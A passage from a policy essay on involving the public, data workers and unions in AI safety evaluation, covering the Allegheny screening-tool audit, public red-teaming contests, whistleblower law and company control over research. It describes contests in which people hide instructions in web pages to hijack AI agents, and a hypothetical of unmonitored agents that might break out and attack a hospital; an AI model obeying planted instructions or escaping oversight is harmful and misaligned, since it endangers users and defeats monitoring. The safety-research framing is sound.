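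Chicago is the most convincing of these cases because the volunteers changed the categories. A model trained on the official categories would have hidden the same allegations they did, and would still have scored as accurate when tested against them. But the new labels record what people alleged, which may not be what happened, and a model trained on them will copy the volunteers' mistakes. Asking several people to label the same complaint would catch some of those mistakes.

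The project also involved residents in interpretation. Invisible Institute's *Beneath the Surface* describes events held before publication, some for Black women and non-binary people, some for Black men and some for anyone interested. The project's leader said the aim was to respect people who had lived through such abuse. Residents can also help researchers avoid misreading a trend. If complaints fall, residents may know whether officers are behaving better or people have given up complaining.

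### The Allegheny child-welfare tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* states that staff began using the tool in August 2016, after a multi-year process that included community engagement, ethical review and independent evaluation. The tool estimates the chance that the county will take a child into foster care within two years, then converts it to a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers about 5% of the children in the data used to test the tool.

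*The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), examines how those scores were shown to staff. The developers mostly measured accuracy for each child separately, but staff saw a single score or label for the whole household, based largely on its highest-scoring child. In the audit's example, a call is about a five-year-old with a score of 5, but the household's other children, aged 10 and 15, have scores of 10 and 18. The county's rules label the family "high risk", which leads to an investigation unless a supervisor intervenes.

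Large families reach this threshold more easily. The top three scores cover about 15% of children, so if siblings' scores were independent, a family with three children would have a 39% chance of at least one child scoring that high (1 − 0.85³). The real figure is probably lower because siblings share much of their history. But family size didn't explain the racial gap the auditors found. The high-risk household label applied to 33% of Black households and 20% of others, although the two groups' individual scores were similar except at the very top and bottom.

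The auditors also retrained the model without some of its data. The developers had measured accuracy as the chance that the tool ranks a child whom the county later removed above one whom it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Leaving out juvenile probation records lowered this score from 0.739 to 0.737. Those records had caused 27% of Black households and 9% of others to be flagged. Statistics can't settle whether such a small gain in accuracy justifies flagging so many families. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a similar dispute over records of public benefits, which the tool's creators defended on grounds of accuracy. Affected families can contribute to these decisions, since a parent who had once been in the county jail, even without a conviction, could never remove that flag.

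The audit is a better case for giving independent researchers access to data than for involving the public, although HRDAG, which worked on it, presents it as a case for public involvement. Statisticians found these problems in the county's records and could have done so without knowing any of the families. The county had also consulted the community before launch, but the disputed choices remained.

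The audit also doesn't settle whether using the tool makes racial disparities worse. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a child-protection algorithm, found that giving staff access to it reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children, though the estimates were imprecise. The audit compared how the tool labels different families, while the experiment compared staff decisions with and without a tool. The two findings are compatible because an algorithm can give Black families unfairly high scores and still be less biased than staff deciding on their own.

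Matias and Price draw many of their cases from their own work, and none of the cases compares the same study with and without affected people. The cases show that participation can reveal serious errors, but not how often it does or whether a good outside expert would have found them too.

### What happens when a measure leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, offer a mathematical reason to worry about omissions. Their model has five main assumptions:

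- A person values several things, and more of each is better.
- The AI system maximises a measure that rises with everything it includes but leaves out at least one thing the person values.
- The things compete for limited resources, so pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad for the person.
- The system keeps going until it has raised its measure as far as it can.
- Something the measure omits can fall very low.

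Under these assumptions, the system eventually makes the person worse off than they were when it started. The loss has no limit if the omitted thing can fall without limit.

For example, suppose software divides 64 staff hours a week at a clinic between answering patients quickly and checking that they understood the advice. Doubling the hours spent on either adds one point of benefit. If x is the hours spent on speed and y the hours spent on checking, the total benefit is log₂(x) + log₂(y), with x + y = 64. The clinic tells the software to maximise speed.

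| Hours on speed | Hours on checking | Benefit from speed (measured) | Benefit from checking (omitted) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 8.8 |
| 32 | 32 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 56 | 8 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| 63 | 1 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| 63.75 | 0.25 | 6.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 |

The total rises at first because the clinic had been too slow. Past 32 hours, each further hour improves speed less and reduces understanding more, but a manager who watched just the speed score would see only improvement.

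This supports asking patients what the measure leaves out, since they notice when they no longer understand the advice. It also suggests that asking once isn't enough, because the result holds even if the measure covers 99 things out of 100, and what matters most changes as the system reallocates resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each step is an improvement if the person keeps switching the measure to whatever matters most at that point, and if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough. The person must also be able to turn the system off, which is much more power than most consultations offer.

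Another remedy, besides participation, is to stop the system from changing anything its measure omits. A partial version would require the clinic to spend at least 16 hours on checking. The total would then end at 9.6, even if the software optimized only for speed.

The argument is less useful when people disagree, because its model contains one person with fixed preferences. In practice, some patients would trade understanding for speed and others wouldn't. The argument also doesn't show that affected people are the best judges of what a safety test is missing, since a doctor might notice it first. An incomplete test does this kind of damage only if someone optimises for it, for example by training a model until it passes.

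Participants need to see how a measure weighs things as well as what it includes, because a measure can fail even if it covers everything people value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a measure can fail badly if it gives even a little credit for a step towards the goal. In its main example, a system can stay at an intermediate step indefinitely because that step earns a twentieth of the final reward. Similarly, a clinic that rewarded booked appointments could get more bookings without improving health.

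### Public attack-testing from 2023 to 2026

The first large public attack-testing event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. ITPro Today reported that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their rules but easy to trick into stating falsehoods. The developers had some influence over how the public learned of the results. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) shows that employees of Cohere and Google helped write the final report, which the event's partners reviewed in advance.

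The next year's event concentrated on one model, OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), the organisers were now interested in how to report flaws, whereas the 2023 contest had rewarded single prompts that produced a bad answer. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that the 495 hackers submitted evidence to a panel from OLMo's safety programme, which ruled on changes to the model's documentation and paid cash to those who had shown that a change was necessary. This is the clearest record of a developer's response to any of these events, but the panel corrected only the documentation and left the model unchanged, and the developer was judging complaints about its own work.

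Later organisers recruited testers from outside hacker conventions. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the US government's 2024 ARIA pilot, which enrolled 457 people to attack three models online, and a Singaporean challenge on cultural bias in nine countries and languages. Local testers have a clear advantage in finding cultural bias, since an engineer in California may not recognise an insult in Tamil or Thai.

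Contests have also grown. In spring 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan ran one in which people made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes, or 3.4% of attempts. Contestants were trying to cause 44 specific kinds of harm and could repeat whatever worked, so this rate isn't the chance that a model will misbehave in ordinary use.

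In October 2026 Gray Swan opened a contest with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants hide instructions in web pages or forum posts to hijack AI agents that read them. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that this work now takes much more technical skill, and that fewer people can and will do it. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. The company now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, thinks a student without a technical background could still become competent fairly quickly.

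Fredrikson also told Kahn that developers have made their models substantially more robust since 2024, when clever contestants could usually break the best models within about a day. The contests may have helped, but developers have also done extensive testing themselves, and little public evidence links a contestant's discovery to a specific fix.

Public testing can inform communities as well as help developers repair models. The term "experimental publics" describes the temporary groups that form around public testing events and work out, as they test, what should count as a failure. In February 2024, organisers in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, held an event that combined attack-testing with trying out AI for everyday needs. One participant found it too advanced for beginners. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) recommends building events around a community's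 own concerns and teaching people how these systems fail. Such events could give residents reasons to question a school or council that wants to use AI, even if the developer never changes the model.

### Community-written tests and disagreement between raters

Communities can also write tests that anyone can rerun. The Collective Intelligence Project, which worked with Anthropic on the public constitution, runs Weval, an open platform for this. A contributor writes questions and lists what a good answer should contain. Weval puts the questions to several models and uses other models to check their answers against the list. A tenants' group might ask what to do when a landlord changes the locks, and require the answer to mention the local law and an emergency helpline.

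These tests cost little and can cover places that developers overlook. But a landlords' association could write a test too, with a different idea of a good answer. The models that mark the answers may be wrong about local law, and developers can train their models on published questions. A second group should check such a test before anyone relies on it, and the organisers should keep some questions private.

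Many other safety tests depend on people who rate a model's answers, and raters disagree for reasons other than carelessness. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) found that Americans who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. To study such differences, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected ratings for *DICES Dataset* from more than 100 people for each of 350 chatbot conversations. A typical test might use three or five raters.

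Averaging ratings can hide the objections of the people most affected. Suppose 100 people, 20 of them from a minority group, rate an answer that mocks that group. If 16 of the 20 and 8 of the other 80 call the answer unsafe, only 24% of all raters object and the answer passes a majority vote. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that predicts how individual raters would respond and lets a developer choose the mix of people on a simulated jury. When practitioners chose more diverse juries, 14% of the system's decisions about online comments changed. Someone still has to choose the jury, but outsiders can at least see the choice and challenge it.

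Simulating a jury is different from asking people. The same issue has come up in health research, where *Amplifying missing voices in healthcare research* presents Panelyze, software that simulates panels of patients. Its creators say it should add to human involvement and never replace it. *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?* replies that such tools could still crowd out patients and reproduce the biases in their training data. In the Oxford experiment on medical advice, simulated patients did much better than real people, which gives this worry some support. A simulated panel may help researchers rehearse a meeting, but it is a poor way to learn about experiences they haven't had.

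### Unpaid work and borrowed approval

Participation can benefit a developer far more than the participants. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) call one version of this "participation-washing". They point out that people already do unpaid work for AI, for example when they label pictures to prove they are human. Consultation can also make a product look as if the public had approved it. In *Power to the People?*, Abeba Birhane and colleagues also warn that companies can co-opt participation, and that participation can't solve every problem with AI.

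The 2025 contest paid $171,800 in prizes. If each of the 1.8 million attempts took one minute, contestants worked 30,000 hours for less than $6 an hour on average, and many presumably won nothing. Some enjoyed it or gained a reputation, so it would be wrong to call them all exploited. But a student who took part in one public event worried that companies were collecting data worth more to them than her feedback. The Chicago volunteers gave their time to a local organisation rather than a company, and it published what they found about their own police.

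Paying participants is the simplest remedy, and it allows people who can't afford to miss a shift to take part. *Elevating lived experience in overdose prevention* describes an advisory board in Arizona that pays people with experience of drug use and shares decisions with them. But a developer that pays participants can stop inviting those it finds difficult. Paying them from an independent fund would avoid this. The problem is worse for data workers, who depend on this kind of pay.

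Owning data can give a community more lasting power. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected more than 300 hours of speech from volunteers to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It kept control of the recordings and licenses them only for uses that benefit Māori. Participants in an AI evaluation could similarly let a developer use their prompts to fix a model but not to build an unrelated product.

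Giving a community a say over publication needs more care. The community may have good reason to remove details that identify someone, or to publish its own interpretation of the results. But nobody should trust a study if the community or the developer could suppress findings it disliked. The parties could agree before the study starts that each may comment and add a dissent, but neither may block publication.

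None of this makes a developer act on what it learns. An essay from the Social Science Research Council observes that communities can report harm clearly and still be ignored, and argues that they should have the right to interrupt a system before the harm spreads. A developer is unlikely to give contestants that right over a frontier model. It could more easily accept a duty to reply publicly within, say, 60 days, either describing the fix or explaining why it won't make one. It couldn't write 62,000 separate replies, so organisers would need to group successful attacks by the flaw behind them. The developer could withhold details that might help an attacker until it had fixed the flaw or a set deadline had passed.

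## What workers can contribute, and what protects them

Contest entrants and volunteers see an AI system for a few hours, while some workers see one for months and notice things that tests don't record. Employees of frontier developers know the most about unreleased models. Their skills are scarce, so managers have reason to listen, but they can lose shares worth more than several years' salary if they speak out. Data workers know how people produced the ratings behind a safety score. They have much less power, because an outsourcing company can replace them within days and the job may be their only income. Nurses, drivers and office staff whose employers adopt AI know how it performs on a busy day. What they can safely do about a problem depends largely on whether they have a union or a works council (an elected body that represents staff within a company).

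### From 13 signatures to more than 1,300

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that without effective government oversight, staff are among the few people who can hold developers to account, yet confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company itself. They asked developers to accept four principles:

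1. Don't enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or take away shares because of it.
2. Give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. Allow open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets.
4. Don't punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

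*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of frontier developers, appeared on 28 July 2026 and had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) points out that they don't ask any company to slow down now, although Landemore and Tang describe the statement as a call for an international slowdown.

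In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the first day. Of the 1,134 people on it, 24% were anonymous, compared with 46% in 2024. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a count in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

Signing the 2026 statement was safer than signing the 2024 letter, partly because the employers agreed with it. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and both companies endorsed the statement. The 2024 letter asked companies to give up some control over their staff, whereas the 2026 statement asked a government for something the companies also wanted. The statement is good evidence that many insiders worry about automated AI research, but it doesn't show that they could safely oppose their employer.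 One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, argued that democratic decisions about the pace of AI are impossible unless the public and policymakers know what developers are training and using internally.

Staff have sometimes changed a company's decision. After thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage, Google let the contract expire and published ethical principles, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. But the employees gained no lasting right to a say. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in 2025, and Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* reported that hundreds of its AI researchers were protesting again in April 2026. A single resignation can matter too. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms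 and beyond*, relays a report that an Anthropic researcher's departure largely motivated senators to work on a bipartisan safety bill.

### One disclosure under three sets of rules

Suppose an engineer at a large developer in San Francisco discovers that nobody is monitoring some of the AI agents in an internal test. She thinks one of them could break out and attack a hospital network, but her manager tells her to drop the subject. Her protection if she reports the risk depends on which rules apply.

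| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees; only some of them for reports of lawful dangers | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former staff, contractors, shareholders and job applicants |
| What they may report | A possible catastrophe, or a breach of the law | A breach of federal law, a neglected danger, or security weak enough to allow theft of advanced AI | A breach of the AI Act |
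| Whom they may tell | Managers, the attorney general or a federal authority | Managers, regulators, law enforcement or Congress | The company, an authority and, in some cases, the public |
| Remedies for retaliation | Damages, legal fees and court orders | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Remedies under national law |

SB 53's whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces in full, fully protects the engineer only if she is a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, says this could include everyone who works on information security or just part of the safety team. A court may have to decide. The section wouldn't cover her at all if she were a contractor, as many attack-testers are. Legislators removed contractors from the bill,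 according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

She also needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial and could contribute to a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. An attack on a single hospital might fall short. A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't count, however large. She would have an easier case if the company had broken its own safety framework, because SB 53 makes that unlawful and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking. Employees therefore have less to report if the developer's framework is vague.

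The engineer can go to the attorney general, but SB 53 doesn't protect her if she goes to a journalist. She could also use the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide for covered employees. The company has to update her every month. It must also share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone accused in a report. She can use the channel if she acts in good faith, but she is protected against retaliation only if she has reasonable cause. If she sent an honest but poorly founded report and a colleague worked out that it was hers, she might lose her job and have no claim under this section.

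If a company fires a worker who made a report, she must show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. A judge can issue a temporary order against retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter other staff from speaking up. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum for other breaches of SB 53, so her lawsuit is a greater threat to the company than the regulator is.

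The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which a bipartisan group introduced in May 2025, would give a worker more protection. She could report a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, and the danger wouldn't have to involve a minimum number of deaths. She would first complain to the Department of Labor. If it hadn't decided within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and get a jury trial. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

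Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that federal law has protected government employees who report such dangers for decades, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe for that protection to apply. Employers can fairly object that a broad right to report would put trade secrets at risk. The bill partly addresses this by protecting reports to officials and managers but not to the press. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the bill covers more people and more kinds of disclosure than SB 53 while safeguarding employers' legitimate interests. In June 2026 the bill's sponsors offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

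In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. An engineer in Paris could report a breach within her company or go directly to an authority, such as the AI Office, which has an online reporting tool. If the authority didn't act in time, or the danger to the public was imminent, she could tell the press. If her employer then dismissed her, it would have to prove it had another reason. The directive also protects relatives who might suffer at work because of her report. SB 53 doesn't protect relatives, although LawAI points out that couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

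The EU rules cover breaches of the law rather than dangers in general. But the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce systemic risks, so neglecting a danger may itself be a breach. The engineer in San Francisco could also report to the AI Office, though a European court would have trouble getting her job back.

### Shares, secrecy and the problem of proof

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the 13 signatories, risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent a protected report, and the federal bill would override such contracts, but neither gives staff a general right to criticise their employer in public.

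Shares can deter people even without such a contract. Developers often pay staff partly in shares they receive over several years, and people who leave lose any they haven't yet received. Suppose the engineer earns $300,000 a year and is due another $3 million in shares over four years. If she won under the federal bill two years after her dismissal, double back pay would come to $1.2 million. She would also have missed $1.5 million in shares. The bill doesn't specify whether shares count as pay, but Congress could settle this by adding a sentence. If they do count, the company would owe her another $3 million.

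Problems of proof are harder to fix by law. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says his supervisor fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to brief company leaders on safety. SB 53 wasn't yet in force. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim argues in his lawsuit that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would act unlawfully. He presumably needs that argument because California's older law protects only people who report lawbreaking.

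In *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Huo (2026) reports that three former employees say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety, while the company says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. An employee who copies a document to prove a danger gives the company a legitimate-sounding reason to fire them. Giving an official the power to demand such documents directly from the company would protect staff as well as the public.

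### How a data worker's judgement enters a model

In a common training method, a data worker reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better or safer one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the estimated chance that a worker prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

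Suppose careful raters choose the safer of two answers 90% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.2 between the answers' scores in the reward model. A new quota then leaves them so little time that they guess on 30% of the pairs. They now choose the safer answer 78% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5), and the gap shrinks to about 1.3. This gives the chatbot a weaker incentive to be safe, and an engineer who sees only the ratings might conclude that the answers were harder to tell apart.

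Even careful raters disagree. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), and they agreed with one another roughly 73% of the time.

Data workers also test models by attacking them, and other workers grade the results. Developers train models on the failures and may keep some of the prompts for later evaluations. A good safety score can therefore mean that the model is safe, or that the attackers had poor instructions and a tight deadline. Developers increasingly use AI models for grading, but people still write the guidelines and check samples.

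Raters could tell an evaluator which of those explanations is more likely. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor that rated answers from Google's Gemini, had told its workers to stop skipping prompts that needed specialist knowledge and instead rate the parts they understood and add a note. Google replied that the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. Still, the raters knew that people without medical training had contributed to the scores for medical answers, which no one could tell from the average score.

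An evaluator could also ask raters how long they had for each item, which harms the guidelines gave them no way to flag, and whether colleagues were using chatbots to do the work. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33% to 46% of crowd workers had used a language model for a summarising task.

### What workers in Nairobi reported

In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech, and used the labels to build a filter for toxic text. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023 that the workers, in Nairobi, took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts set Sama's rate at $12.50 an hour. Sama said the rate also covered its other costs. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the material had left them mentally scarred. In July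 2023, former workers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate and said nobody had properly told them what the job involved before they signed.

In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which began publishing in 2024, data workers investigate their own industry. Fasica Gebrekidan, who had moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, wrote about lasting mental illness and drug dependency among her fellow moderators. Workers may tell a former colleague things they would not tell a visiting academic. The approach is less suited to measuring how common a problem is, because people with complaints are more likely to take part.

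Daniel Motaung, a moderator who had tried to organise a union, sued Meta and Sama in Kenya in 2022, and more than 180 moderators sued over their dismissals the next year. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in September 2024. Its ruling allowed the cases to continue but didn't decide who was right. A Kenyan psychiatrist who assessed moderators for the second case diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them. They had volunteered for the assessment and were suing, so we can't tell from this figure what share of all moderators are ill, but it is too large to dismiss as a few fragile individuals. These moderators removed Facebook posts rather than rating chatbot answers, though the two jobs can involve the same kinds of material.

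American whistleblower law gives raters in Nairobi almost no protection. SB 53 doesn't cover contractors. The federal bill does, but it doesn't mention work abroad, and American courts generally assume that a law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. An external evaluator could partly make up for this by requiring the developer to release raters from their confidentiality agreements for an interview without managers present. The evaluator would also have to keep their names from the outsourcing company, because the company can end a contract without giving a reason.

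### A say before an employer adopts AI

German works councils have some of the strongest rights over AI at work. An employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. This is partnership on Arnstein's ladder, because neither side can impose its choice. When a council has to assess an AI system, it can also call in an expert at the employer's expense.

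The council's veto right is limited. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg held that a company could let staff use ChatGPT through their own private accounts without the council's agreement, because the company couldn't see how they used it. The veto protected employees from surveillance, but not from bad advice given by ChatGPT.

American workers depend more on collective agreements. The Writers Guild of America won one of the best-known in 2023, after a 148-day strike against the Hollywood studios. It ran until May 2026, and its main clauses on AI worked as follows:

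1. AI can't count as a writer, so a studio can't use machine-written text to reduce a writer's credit.
2. A studio can't require a writer to use AI, though a writer may use it with the studio's consent.
3. A studio must tell a writer if material it hands over came from AI.
4. The union keeps the right to argue that training AI on writers' work breaks the agreement or the law.
5. At the union's request, each studio must meet it at least twice a year, under a confidentiality agreement, to discuss how it uses and intends to use generative AI.

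The second clause gives each writer a veto over their own work. The third gives writers a fact they need to judge the material they receive. The fourth postpones a dispute that neither side could win at the time. Only the fifth lets the union discuss a system before a studio adopts it, but the studio doesn't have to change its plans. Confidentiality also keeps the union from warning anyone else. ZeniMax, a games company owned by Microsoft, went further in 2023 when it agreed to notify its union if AI might affect members' work and to bargain on request.

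Unions want laws that would extend such rights to workers without an agreement. Britain's Trades Union Congress drafted a bill in 2024 that would make employers assess a high-risk AI system and consult workers before using it. California's unions backed a bill that would have required notice before an employer used software to make decisions about staff, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2025. The EU's AI Act requires employers only to inform workers and their representatives before putting a high-risk system into use. Consultation would be more useful to safety evaluators than notice alone. For example, the Kenyan clinicians who ignored good advice from an AI tool could have explained why its warnings were easy to ignore.

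Some unions have also joined campaigns about AI in general. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the main American union federation, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), a statement on keeping humans in charge of AI. More than 40 organisations endorsed it in total, including AI safety groups and Christian conservatives. This shows that unions are willing to work on more than pay and jobs, but signing required little of them and gave their members no new rights at work.

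### Whose interests staff and unions defend

AI developers' employees share in their company's profits. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. A sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion was pending. Many employees may sincerely have thought the board was wrong, but outsiders couldn't tell how much the money had influenced them. Other staff may overestimate the risks, since people who choose a career in AI safety probably see more danger than average.

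Unions have mixed motives too. The Teamsters, who represent American truck drivers, have repeatedly backed California bills that would require a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks. The union cites road safety, but it would have reason to want drivers in the cabs even if the trucks were safer without them. The teachers' union that endorsed the declaration had accepted money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 for a $23 million project to train teachers in AI.

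These are good reasons not to let workers alone decide whether a system is safe, but weaker reasons to ignore what they report. A regulator can check whether an alarm failed or a quota doubled, whatever the motive of the person who reported it. Companies that assess their own models have a conflict of interest at least as large as the workers'.

### Safety committees in factories and mines

Other industries have long given workers a formal role in safety. In Britain, unions that an employer recognises can appoint safety representatives, who may inspect the workplace every three months and investigate accidents. If two of them ask for a safety committee, the employer must set one up.

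*Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995) compared British factories, adjusting for other differences between them. Factories with a joint committee whose worker members were all appointed by unions had 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees than those where managers alone made safety decisions. The committees may not explain the whole difference, because factories that accept them may also be better run in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

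In American coal mines, workers' representatives can accompany government inspectors and demand an immediate inspection. Alison Morantz's *Coal Mine Safety* (2013) found that unionised underground mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% fewer deaths between 1993 and 2010. Yet they reported more injuries in total, probably because their miners were more willing to report minor ones. AI regulators should expect something similar. If staff get better protection, reported incidents may rise even as systems become safer, and a developer may have few reports because its employees are afraid to make them.

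Miners have a strong motive to prevent accidents that could kill them, whereas an engineer at a frontier developer would mostly be protecting strangers. Chemical plants are a closer comparison, since a major leak can kill the neighbours as well as the staff. Since 1992, American employers have had to consult workers when they analyse how dangerous chemicals might escape, and the team must include someone with experience of the process. But nobody can measure the effect of these rules on rare disasters as precisely as Morantz measured injuries.

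A developer could set up a similar committee, with elected engineers and representatives of its contractors' raters. Members would need to see evaluation results and be free to call in a regulator. They could also have a power like that of safety representatives in Sweden, who can stop a job when they see an immediate and serious danger to workers, until the regulator decides whether it can resume. The engineer who found the unmonitored agents could use that power to halt the internal test before anyone outside the company was at risk.

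## Company control over safety research and evidence

Workers can report what they see, but most public evidence about frontier models comes from the developers or from outsiders they have given access. A developer can influence that evidence without falsifying anything. It can pay for a study, recruit its researchers, deny them access, narrow their questions, give them too little time or decide what they may publish.

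### How developers can influence a study

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. A month later OpenAI announced a record score on it, and Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Epoch's contract had prevented it from naming its funder earlier, and it later said it should have pushed harder for openness. Readers of the original announcement couldn't take the funding into account, though none of this shows that the score was wrong.

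Job offers can create a conflict of interest even if the developer pays nothing for the research. METR took no payment for its 2026 assessment of Anthropic, but one member of its team had discussed a role at the company, received an offer and declined it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague who had no such conflict. Few people can evaluate frontier models well, and developers want to hire them, so such conflicts are likely to be common.

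Developers also decide who may use their models. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (Marcus and Southen, 2024) showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. The company banned Southen after he reported his first results, and again when he opened a new account. The terms of access matter too, because a developer that can read an evaluator's questions could train its model to answer them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, notes that Anthropic says it uses settings that prevent it from storing external evaluators' inputs.

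A developer can also drop a question from an outside review before the reviewer has answered it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached a conclusion.

Short deadlines limit what testers can find. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, *Financial Times*, 2025) reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with new models, when earlier testers had had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Automation may speed up tests that OpenAI already knows how to run, but people usually need time to find a danger nobody has thought of.

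Control over publication is the most direct of these powers. In 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google staff from it. Gebru objected and lost her job, though Google says it accepted her resignation. The paper still came out in March 2021 because two of its authors worked at a university. Companies can also use confidentiality agreements to restrict what external evaluators publish.

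### Topics that company papers neglect

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined what companies publish when they choose their own questions. The team collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the team counted it as half an OpenAI paper.

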